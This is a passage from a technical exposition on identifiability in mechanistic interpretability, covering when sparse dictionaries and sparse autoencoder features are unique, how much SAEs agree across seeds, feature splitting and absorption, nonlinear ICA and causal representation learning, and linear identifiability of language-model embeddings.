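Any two of these are independent, but d₁ + d₂ − √2·d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. One-sparse codes are unique because 3 is greater than 2. Two-sparse codes are not, because 3 is less than 4. The point (2, 1), for instance, has three:

2d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + √2·d₃ = 2√2·d₃ − d₂.

Whether this activation "contains" d₂ depends on the code. Forbidding negative coefficients rules out only the last code. Choosing the code with the smallest coefficient total selects the second, at 2.41 compared with 3 for the first, but this is an extra criterion, like the one that makes LEACE unique.

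In n dimensions any n + 1 vectors are dependent, so the spark cannot exceed n + 1. For the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small, k can still be as high as 384. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, note that many kinds of random dictionary satisfy the spark condition with very high probability. But a dictionary can satisfy the condition and still be close to ambiguous. Two directions with cosine similarity 0.99 are independent, but replacing one with the other changes the code by a distance of 1.41 and the activation by only 0.14, so a modest reconstruction error could hide the substitution.

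Two other conditions measure how close a dictionary is to ambiguity. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two columns. For any 2k columns, the matrix of their dot products has ones on the diagonal, and the other entries in each row add up to at most (2k − 1)μ in absolute value. If (2k − 1)μ < 1, the matrix is invertible and the columns are independent, so codes are unique. In the example, μ is 0.71, which satisfies this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

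The coherence test is easy to compute but too strict for realistic dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) trains dictionaries of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions with k = 40. For these dictionaries, the test requires a coherence below 0.013, but any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.03, so no dictionary of that size can pass, however it is trained.

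The restricted isometry property is less strict. It requires that, for some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. Applied to v = z − z′, it shows that if two k-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within ε, the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). Codes are therefore unique when the reconstruction is exact and nearly unique when it is good. The drawback is that checking the property directly means examining every set of 2k columns. Computing the spark is no easier. Deciding whether a matrix meets the spark condition is NP-hard, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, so there is no known method that is efficient in every case.

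### Recovering an unknown dictionary

In practice researchers have the activations but not D. The main theorem of Hillar and Sommer says that sparsity can identify both the dictionary and the codes. Let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k of the m columns. For any m and k there is a set of

N = k·C(m, k)²

k-sparse codes with the following property. If a dictionary D satisfies the spark condition and generates data from these codes, then any m-column dictionary that also gives every data point a k-sparse code must equal D, up to the order and scale of the columns. The codes then agree too, up to the same changes.

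The proof is short for k = 1. Each data point lies along one column of D, so one point per column is enough. A rival dictionary needs a column along each of these m lines and has only m columns, so its columns must lie along the same lines as D's. For larger k, each data point lies in the space spanned by k columns of D, and the theorem uses k·C(m, k) points in each such space. A rival dictionary has only C(m, k) sets of k columns, so at least k of those points must use the same set. That set must then span the same space as the original k columns. Hillar and Sommer then prove a lemma that recovers the individual columns from the way these spaces overlap.

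With 16 columns and k = 3, there are 560 ways to choose the active columns, so N is 940,800. If the nonzero coefficients are random, k + 1 points for each choice are enough with probability one, which reduces N to 2,240. But with 4,096 columns and k = 40, there are about 10⁹⁶ choices, far more than any dataset could cover. These sample sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a smaller dataset doesn't prove ambiguity.

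*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) shows that far fewer points can suffice when the dictionary has no more columns than dimensions. With r columns and k-sparse codes, on the order of r³/(r − k)² points are enough if they are well spread. The paper also gives an example of nine points in three dimensions that two different three-column dictionaries describe equally well with two-sparse codes. Each plane spanned by two columns contains three of the points. Another set of nine points, split four, three and two between the planes, determines the dictionary uniquely. The arrangement of the data can matter as much as the amount, although random points would almost never be arranged ambiguously.

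Garfinkle and Hillar extend the theorem to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered columns grows at most in proportion to it. Their version also requires fewer samples, 17,936 in the example with 16 columns, because not every combination of k columns has to occur. It is enough that every column appears in the same number of combinations and that, for each column, the combinations containing it have no other column in common.

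This matters when the researcher overestimates the size of the dictionary, which is likely if nobody knows how many concepts a network represents. Suppose the true dictionary has 100 directions, with k = 10. If the directions are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid and the combinations that occur are its rows and columns, any dictionary of 110 directions that fits enough data must contain at least 90 of the true ones. If the directions are arranged around a circle and the combinations are the 100 runs of ten neighbours, the dictionary is guaranteed to contain only ten of the true directions.

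Features that always occur together violate the requirement about combinations. Suppose a network represents thunder by a direction a and lightning by a direction b, and no text in the dataset activates one without the other. If their strengths always have the same ratio, a single direction explains both. If the ratio varies, the data spread over the plane spanned by a and b, and other pairs of directions in that plane fit equally well, as in the rotation problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without additional assumptions. Adding text about lightning without thunder would help, while adding more text of the same kind does not.

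### How sparse autoencoders differ from the theory

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary D together with an encoder that computes codes. The encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix and sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies the resulting code by D to reconstruct the activation. A standard SAE uses ReLU and a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, while a TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients. Researchers call a column of D, together with its coefficients on different inputs, a feature.

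In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that training pushes TopK SAEs towards the conditions of the uniqueness theorem. The codes are k-sparse by design, and training reduces the reconstruction error. If the encoder also recovered every k-sparse code z from Dz, the spark condition would follow. Two SAEs that met all these conditions on sufficiently varied data would have the same dictionary up to order and scale.

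Real SAEs meet these conditions only approximately. The TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues had an average squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1 from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Training also tests the encoder only on activations that occur, not on every k-sparse code, and it may not find the best solution. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features if the runs share an objective, the data represent the population, training approaches the optimum, and the optimum is unique.

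### Agreement between seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. To compare the SAEs, they paired the features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions, which determine when each feature activates. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

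They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description predicted its activations well. The feature it was paired with in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only that other SAE might have concluded that the network had no such citation feature.

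Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different measure. They paired decoder directions only and averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, the average was 0.80. It ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features, which activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens, to 0.96 for the most common. A language model rated the similarity in meaning between automatic descriptions of paired features at 8.3 out of 10 in the group with the most similar directions and 1.7 in the group with the least similar.

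The two results differ partly because one is an average and the other is the share of pairs that pass a threshold. With an average similarity of 0.8, all the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7 if each has similarity 0.8, but only half pass if half have similarity 1 and the rest have 0.6. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to agree, which makes their measure stricter.

The SAEs also differed in size. Those of Song and colleagues were half as large, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is the agreement possible with careful tuning rather than that of a typical SAE. However, Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, which should have raised their agreement, since they found that it rises with training.

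Results conflict on which type of SAE is more reproducible. Song and colleagues found TopK and the closely related BatchTopK the most consistent of seven types on Pythia-160M, whereas Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than standard SAEs on GPT-2. The two studies used different models and training settings, and neither paper isolates the cause.

Low agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that an SAE has missed the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data with 80 true directions. The best matches to the true directions had an average similarity of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77 because they used their surplus features differently. With 800 true directions and only 80 features, these figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Moderate agreement between runs therefore doesn't show whether the dictionary is too large or too small.

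SAEs can reconstruct activations almost equally well and still learn mostly different features. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with between 5 million and 500 million tokens. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features strictly matched features of the largest run, compared with 29% for the SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

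### Random baselines

We can judge an agreement score only by comparing it with the score expected by chance, which depends on the number of dimensions. Pairing two random sets of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions in the same way gives an average similarity of about 0.14, so the 0.80 on Pythia is well above chance.

Chance raises similarity scores more in small artificial tests. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. The TopK SAE recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, and a standard SAE scored 0.63. But 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE did little better than chance.

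Shared starting weights can also raise agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect that another group's success in matching features between SAEs for neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

Interpretability scores need a baseline too. In 2025, Thomas Heap and co-authors trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that automatic interpretability scores were often similar to those for trained transformers. Even a random network's activations depend on the words in its input, so a feature with a clear description may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned.

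### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Even if every run returned the same dictionary, different features could be active on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous k-sparse encoder with k at least 2 has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Their dictionary contains two perpendicular directions and two mixtures of them in the same plane, so either pair can represent any point in the plane. The three codes for (2, 1) arise for the same reason. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAE training produces them.

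The experiments suggest that the problem is real. When Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, the matched dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.813. For each input, they divided the number of features active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. This ratio averaged 0.398, so the two SAEs shared only about 23 of their 40 active features.

Nelson and colleagues then ask when codes are also reproducible. Their condition is a version of restricted isometry that covers only the combinations of features that occur. If S is the set of features active in the code of either of two independent inputs, and D_S contains the corresponding columns of D, then D_S must approximately preserve lengths. To measure how far a dictionary departs from this condition, they average (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of D_SᵀD_S, which all equal 1 if the columns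 are perpendicular. In the plane, the set {d₁, d₂} scores 0 and {d₁, d₃} scores 0.5. With all three directions, one eigenvalue is zero because of the same linear dependence that made the codes ambiguous. To reduce computation, they use the 2k largest coefficients for each input, before the encoder discards any, instead of sampling pairs of inputs. These coefficients tend to belong to features that are easy to confuse.

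Their main theorem concerns two SAEs that satisfy this condition and have low reconstruction error on every input. If the combinations of active features and the sizes of their coefficients vary enough, the two SAEs' dictionaries and codes approximately agree, up to order and sign. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The variety assumption excludes features that always occur together. While checking the proof in the proof assistant Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and strengthened it. The theorem applies only to inputs like the training data and does not establish that the shared features are the ones the network uses.

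The proposed identifiable SAE, or iSAE, changes a TopK SAE in two ways. It keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, as in the existing AbsTopK design. This lets one feature represent two opposite directions, for which a TopK SAE often needs two features. The iSAE also adds the eigenvalue measure to the training loss as a penalty. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the single encoding step with five, each of which revises the previous code.

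On artificial data from 4,096 random directions, these changes worked almost perfectly. The overlap of active features rose from 0.113 for TopK to 0.997 for iSAE-ME. On Pythia-160M the results were mixed:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active features | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
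| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

The plain AbsTopK SAE was the most reproducible by all three measures of agreement, and the new penalty made it less so. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction. Its codes were numerically closer than those of TopK, but had slightly less overlap in which features were active. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, the penalty instead raised the overlap from 0.524 for AbsTopK to 0.585, but the five-step encoder reduced it to 0.356. No iSAE improved on TopK in both reconstruction and overlap in either model.

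Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to optimization, though they acknowledge that their dictionaries may also be too small. The theorem is consistent with either explanation, because it guarantees close agreement only when the reconstruction error is small, and the errors in the table are large.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) uses a different constraint. It trains an SAE to reconstruct activations from its first feature alone, then from its first two, and so on, which encourages the SAE to put the most useful features first. On artificial data with 100 true directions in 80 dimensions, the average similarity to the true directions was 0.814, against 0.479 for an ordinary TopK SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, the order of the features was more consistent than in Matryoshka SAEs, which apply the same idea to a few large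 groups of features. The average similarity between runs was lower, although the earliest features agreed better. A location claim doesn't depend on the order of the features, so ordered SAEs are useful for localization only to the extent that ordering also makes the directions more reproducible.

### Dictionary size and feature splitting

A larger SAE has more features, and some of them may divide up what a single feature covers in a smaller SAE. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a small SAE may have one feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, where a larger one has separate features for the letters and the digits. In a related effect, feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on some of its examples because a more specific feature activates on them instead. A feature for words that start with S might activate on most such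 words but not on "short", which has its own feature.

The training objective can produce absorption even if the network represents the general concept without exceptions. Suppose the network represents a dog by d₁ = (1, 0) and adds d₂ = (0, 1) if the dog is a labrador, so the activation for a labrador is (1, 1). A dictionary containing d₁ and d₂ reconstructs this activation with two coefficients of 1, which sum to 2. A dictionary containing d₁ and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2 needs only one coefficient, √2 ≈ 1.41. Both dictionaries have two features and reconstruct every example exactly, but a standard SAE is trained with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though its "dog" feature, d₁, never activates on labradors.

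*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a more general condition for this kind of objective. In an optimal dictionary, no feature activates only when another feature is active. A labrador feature that activates only when the dog feature is active violates this condition. Splitting and absorption both remove the violation by making the features mutually exclusive.

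The same calculation shows why counting an SAE's features does not estimate the number of concepts in the network. If an SAE reconstructs an activation from two features, a single feature pointing directly at that activation would give the same reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. Given enough features, the objective therefore has an optimal solution with one feature for every data point. Fewer features are needed if several data points lie in the same direction from the SAE's bias, or if some lie so close to it that they need no feature.

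Dorrell tested the condition on a published SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2 small. None of about 14 million feature pairs violated it on the web text used for training, but some did when he ran the SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on computer code. One feature responded to islands and beaches in the web text, but in code it activated inside nested indentations, always together with a more general indentation feature. A description of what a feature represents may therefore hold only for the kind of text used to train the SAE.

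### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there may be a correct dictionary to find, despite these results. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed dictionary of M directions, with at most K active at once, and that this dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property. They also assume that inputs thoroughly explore all combinations of K features. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same kind can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K features per input, and any dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K features on some inputs. They call the features of the original dictionary atomic.

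Real SAEs are usually too small to contain every atomic feature, so Peng and colleagues also prove what they call a recovery principle. An SAE that is near the optimum for its size, and has the right sparsity, recovers the most common atomic features. The guarantee covers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features too rare to fit in the dictionary. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more. They still cannot separate features that always occur together.

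They tested the theory by training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on each of two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the proportion was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

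These results are evidence against the view that larger SAEs simply replace broad features with narrower ones. They do not prove that atomic features exist, because the SAE objective might favour the same common groupings of texts even if the network had no fixed dictionary. Principal component analysis is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, since its directions must be perpendicular and depend heavily on the dataset.

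In some cases Peng and colleagues saw splitting reverse. The best feature for text beginning with the letter "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features per input as the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features.

The two theories concern different objectives, so this need not contradict Dorrell's conclusion that splitting can continue indefinitely. Dorrell's objective penalises the total size of the coefficients, so merging two features into one always lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active features, which removes this incentive to merge the general and the specific feature when the SAE has room for both.

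Even when a general and a specific feature both survive, their directions may not be unique. Suppose that a labrador feature with direction b activates only when a dog feature with direction a does. For any number λ,

z₁a + z₂b = (z₁ + λz₂)a + z₂(b − λa).

If λ is positive, both descriptions activate the same features on the same inputs, but they assign different directions to "labrador". Two SAEs could therefore identify exactly the same texts as mentioning labradors, yet give different vectors to subtract from the activations to remove the concept.

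### Location claims based on an SAE

The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the network's true features. A location claim can follow this advice and still be precise. For example, a researcher might report that subtracting a particular feature's contribution at layer 12 lowers a model's score on a set of medical questions by 20 points. If the report specifies the SAE and the questions, it describes a definite intervention on the network, and its truth does not depend on whether another SAE contains the same feature.

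Saying that the network represents the medical knowledge in that feature would be a stronger claim. The effect of removing a feature depends on the code as well as the direction. Removing the contribution of d₁ from the point (2, 1) leaves (0, 1) under the first of its three codes, (1, 1) under the second and (2, 1) under the third. To support the stronger claim, a researcher could train several SAEs with different seeds, find the matching feature in each and check that removing it has a similar effect every time. Even then, all the SAEs could share a distortion that comes from their objective, such as absorption.

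If a feature has no match in other SAEs, it may be better to make claims about a group of features. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and co-authors, who found that features that vary between seeds cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. A claim about such a subspace can be well-posed, like a claim about the plane that the factors span in factor analysis.

SAEs provide much weaker evidence that a capability is absent from a layer, or that deleting some features has removed it. A concept may have a feature only in SAEs trained with other random seeds, or it may be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Dorrell shows that even an optimal dictionary can leave out a feature of the data if that feature varies widely while the dictionary's own features are inactive. Ghosh and colleagues tested SAEs on eight tasks and found that the SAE's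 configuration affected results most in unlearning, which they attempted by suppressing the features associated with a subject.

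## Nonlinear mixing and causal representation learning

ICA and sparse autoencoders both treat an activation as a weighted sum of directions, but a network may combine its variables in other ways. In 2024 Joshua Engels and co-authors found that some language models place the days of the week around a circle, so that the variable is an angle and the activations follow its sine and cosine. To allow for such cases, let z be the list of variables and x the list of activations, with

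x = f(z),

where f may be any smooth function with a smooth inverse. When f is a matrix, linear ICA recovers independent non-Gaussian variables. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough when f is unrestricted, because the same data then have infinitely many descriptions in terms of independent variables.

### Independent variables that are not the sources

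Georges Darmois published the basic construction in the early 1950s. For two observed variables it works as follows:

1. Replace x₁ with y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the probability that the first variable is no larger than the value observed. This is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Replace x₂ with y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), the same probability for the second variable among cases that share the value of x₁.
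3. For every value of x₁, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1. Knowing x₁ therefore gives no information about y₂, so y₁ and y₂ are independent.
4. Stretch y₁ and y₂ separately to give them any other distributions.

No information is lost, because y₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and y₂ together determine x₂.

Suppose that s₁ and s₂ are independent, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, and that a researcher observes x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Write t for the sum. Among cases with the same t, s₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and t, so y₂ = s₂/t. Stretching y₁ and y₂ back into exponential variables gives

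s₁′ = t − log(1 + t) and s₂′ = log(t/s₁).

These are independent and have the same distributions as s₁ and s₂, but each depends on both original sources. The mixing in this example is linear, and linear ICA would have recovered s₁ and s₂. The ambiguity appears only because the researcher also accepts nonlinear solutions.

Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that one can transform the data before the first step, so almost any function of the data can serve as the first "independent component". *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes another family of solutions, produced by applying any map of the unit cube to itself that preserves the uniform distribution.

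A second construction brings back the rotation problem for non-Gaussian sources. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) defines it in three steps. The first step turns each source sᵢ into a standard Gaussian variable, gᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(sᵢ)), where Fᵢ is the source's cumulative distribution function and Φ is that of a standard Gaussian. The second rotates the vector g by any angle, which leaves its distribution unchanged. The third maps each rotated coordinate back with Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(·)). The results are independent and have the same distributions as the original sources. For two sources that are uniform between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation in the second step turns (0.9, 0.5) into (0.82, 0.82). An ordinary rotation would move the corners of the unit square outside it, which is how linear ICA can detect the mistake, but this construction maps the square exactly onto itself.

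Xi and Bloem-Reddy's rule implies that both constructions are undetectable, because an unrestricted f can absorb any smooth invertible change of variables and the new variables have an allowed distribution. A researcher can shrink the equivalence class only by restricting f, restricting the sources further or collecting different data. Excluding the known counterexamples may not be enough. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) considers mixing functions for which small changes in different sources move the data in perpendicular directions. If the true function has this property and at most one source is Gaussian, no Darmois solution has it, but other false solutions may.

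### Auxiliary variables

One kind of additional data is a label u observed with each data point, such as the language of a text or the time of a recording. The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), which Ilyes Khemakhem and co-authors introduced in 2020, assumes that the n hidden variables are independent once u is known, with

p(z | u) ∝ ∏ᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

Here the k functions Tᵢⱼ determine which aspects of variable i the label can change, and λᵢⱼ(u) determines by how much. The theorem also requires f to be one-to-one and the data to include nk + 1 values of u such that subtracting the first value's λ vector from each of the others gives nk linearly independent vectors. With ten variables and k = 2, that means at least 21 values of u.

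Comparing two labels shows why this helps. Ignoring measurement noise,

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)(λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)) + a constant.

The factors qᵢ and the volume change caused by f are the same for both labels, so they cancel. The left side depends only on the data distribution, so it is the same for any two models that fit the data. With enough labels, these equations imply that the T values in one model are a linear function of those in the other, plus a constant.

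The remaining ambiguity depends on the T functions. If the label changes both the means and the variances of Gaussian variables, the variables are identifiable up to order and a separate transformation of each. If it changes only the variances, T is z², and the model recovers the squares but not the signs. If it changes only the means, T is z, and the model may recover an arbitrary linear mixture of the variables, even when the label affects every one of them.

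*ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the strong requirement that the variables be independent given the label. It replaces the product of the qᵢ with a fixed function of all the variables together, so the variables may depend on one another as long as the label acts on each separately. The paper also studies models whose energy is the dot product of features of the data and features of the label. These features are unique up to a linear map if there are enough suitable labels. They are unique up to order and scale if the data features are also nonnegative and cover all nonnegative values, because a rotation would make some of them negative.

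Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that fixing the distributions p(z | u) in advance can remove the remaining ambiguity in iVAE. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls this kind of consistency statistical identifiability and uses structural identifiability only for recovering the variables that produced the data.

### Sparse dependence on sources

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, restrict which sources affect which observations, and use no labels. For every source, some set of observed variables must have only that source in common. For example, if x₁ depends on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₂ and s₃, and x₃ on s₁ and s₃, then x₁ and x₃ share only s₁, x₁ and x₂ share only s₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only s₃. The theorem also assumes that f is smooth and invertible, that the strengths of the dependences vary enough across the data,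 and that the fitted model has no more dependences than the true one. The sources are then identifiable up to order and an invertible transformation of each.

The exponential example fails this condition because both observations depend on s₂, so no set of them singles out s₁. The Darmois solution is also as sparse as the true one, since x₁ depends only on s₁′ and x₂ depends on both new variables.

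Zheng and colleagues also prove a version for linear mixtures of Gaussian sources, where factor analysis cannot determine the rotation. In the example with four tests and two abilities, the localized loadings contain four zeros, and any rotation other than a multiple of 90 degrees removes them all. Thurstone's simple structure therefore identifies the abilities if we assume that the true loadings are the sparsest ones that fit, but the test scores provide no evidence for that assumption.

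### Interventions on hidden causes

ICA assumes independent sources, but causes often affect one another. In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover the hidden causes and the graph of effects between them. They can use datasets collected after interventions, each of which changes how one cause is generated. A perfect intervention also cuts that cause off from its own causes, while a soft intervention may leave those links in place. Researchers don't need to know which cause each intervention targets.

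In 2023, Chandler Squires and co-authors proved a result for linear models, and Julius von Kügelgen and co-authors proved one for general nonlinear models. The numbers below are for n hidden causes.

| | Squires and co-authors | Von Kügelgen and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing of causes into observations | Linear | Any smooth invertible function |
| Effects of causes on one another | Linear | Unrestricted in form |
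| Interventions sufficient for identifiability | One per cause, n in total, plus data without interventions | Two different perfect interventions per cause, 2n in total |
| Remaining ambiguity | Order and scale if the interventions are perfect | Order and an invertible transformation of each cause |

For ten causes, the linear result requires ten interventions and the nonlinear one requires twenty. In the linear case, one intervention per cause is also necessary in general, and soft interventions reveal only which causes are upstream of which others. For two causes, von Kügelgen and co-authors need only one perfect intervention on each, plus data without interventions, provided the distributions don't match in certain finely tuned ways.

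The second intervention helps isolate a single cause. Suppose two datasets come from different perfect interventions on cause i. When we divide one data density by the other, the distributions of all the other causes cancel, as does the volume change caused by f, so the ratio depends only on zᵢ. If we instead compare one intervention with ordinary data, the ratio can also depend on the causes of zᵢ. The researcher needs to know which two datasets share a target, though not what the target is.

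The rotation problem can return when some causes have no interventions. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives an example in which the last two causes are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance and no intervention targets either. Rotating these two leaves every available dataset unchanged, however many interventions there are on the other causes.

### From hidden causes to visible activations

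These theorems concern a researcher who sees only data and wants to recover what produced them. Someone studying a neural network can read every activation and change any of them, but doesn't know which functions of the activations to count as variables. Some of the assumptions carry over better than others:

| Assumption | Counterpart in a trained network |
|---|---|
| Different values of the variables give different activations | Uncertain if the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions |
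| A known label changes the variables | Available, since researchers can choose the language, topic or author of a prompt |
| Given the label, the variables are independent | Unlikely for concepts such as Paris and France |
| Each observation depends on few variables | Possible for hidden units, but depends on the choice of axes elsewhere |
| An intervention changes one variable at a time | Available only after the researcher knows how to change that variable alone |

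The sparsity assumption depends on the choice of axes because it refers to individual observed coordinates. In many transformers, researchers can rotate the activations passed between layers and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing any output. Such a rotation would usually remove a sparse pattern.

The last assumption is close to circular. A researcher can set any activation to any value, but changing "the capital city" and nothing else requires already knowing which activations to change and how. Editing the prompt avoids this problem, but replacing Paris with Rome also changes the country and the likely language. Even an edit that changed only the capital city would intervene on a cause of the text, which may not be a variable that the network uses.

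The network's output provides evidence that the theory of hidden causes doesn't use. Suppose that two neurons hold s₁ + s₂ and s₂ from the exponential example, and that the network outputs s₁. Changing s₂ while holding s₁ fixed has no effect on the output, but changing either s₁′ or s₂′ while holding the other fixed changes it. Interventions can therefore show that s₁ describes this output more simply than the false sources do, even though the variables within each pair are independent and both pairs have the same distribution. The same experiment reveals little about s₂, because changing any other second coordinate while holding s₁ fixed would also have no effect on the output. Methods that match an algorithm's variables to activations through flexible nonlinear maps have a related ambiguity.

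When an assumption holds only approximately, most of these theorems guarantee nothing. Some earlier results assume that the observed variables split into three groups that are independent once the hidden variables are known. In a chest X-ray, how deeply the patient breathed in can affect several regions at once, so the regions remain dependent even when the disease is known. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds the recovery error by a multiple of the size of such a violation. But the bound allows any smooth invertible remixing of the hidden variables, so it does not support a claim about any single one.

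### Why equivalent language models share a linear structure

A stronger result is available for the last layer of a language model, where the mathematical form of the output is known. Let f(x) be the final list of M activations after a text x, called its embedding, and let g(y) be the vector of weights for a possible next token y, called its unembedding. The model's probabilities are

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

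where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models with the same M give the same probabilities for every text and token, their embeddings are related by an invertible linear map. The theorem needs a diversity condition, which requires the embeddings of one model to span all M dimensions, and the differences between its unembeddings to do the same. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions, so it has more than enough tokens to meet the condition.

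The proof uses the same cancellation as iVAE, with the token in place of the label. For a reference token y₀,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

We can choose M tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. If a second model with embeddings f′ and a corresponding matrix L′ assigns the same probabilities, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives f(x) = Af′(x), where A is the same matrix for every text. Because the embeddings f(x) span all M dimensions, A is invertible.

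Angles may still differ between equivalent models. Suppose one model has embedding (f₁, f₂) and two unembedding differences, (1, 0) and (0, 1). An equivalent model could have embedding (f₁ + f₂, f₂) and differences (1, −1) and (0, 1). Both models compute the same dot products, f₁ and f₂, but the differences are perpendicular in the first and 135 degrees apart in the second. A claim that two concepts have perpendicular directions can therefore be true of one model and false of another that behaves identically.

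*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the diversity condition and allows the models to have different numbers of dimensions. In general, only the parts of the embeddings and unembeddings that affect their dot products must be linearly related. Suppose that all embeddings lie in the plane of the first two coordinates and all unembedding differences lie in the plane of the first and third. Only the first coordinate affects the output, so an equivalent model could distort the embeddings' second coordinate in any nonlinear way.

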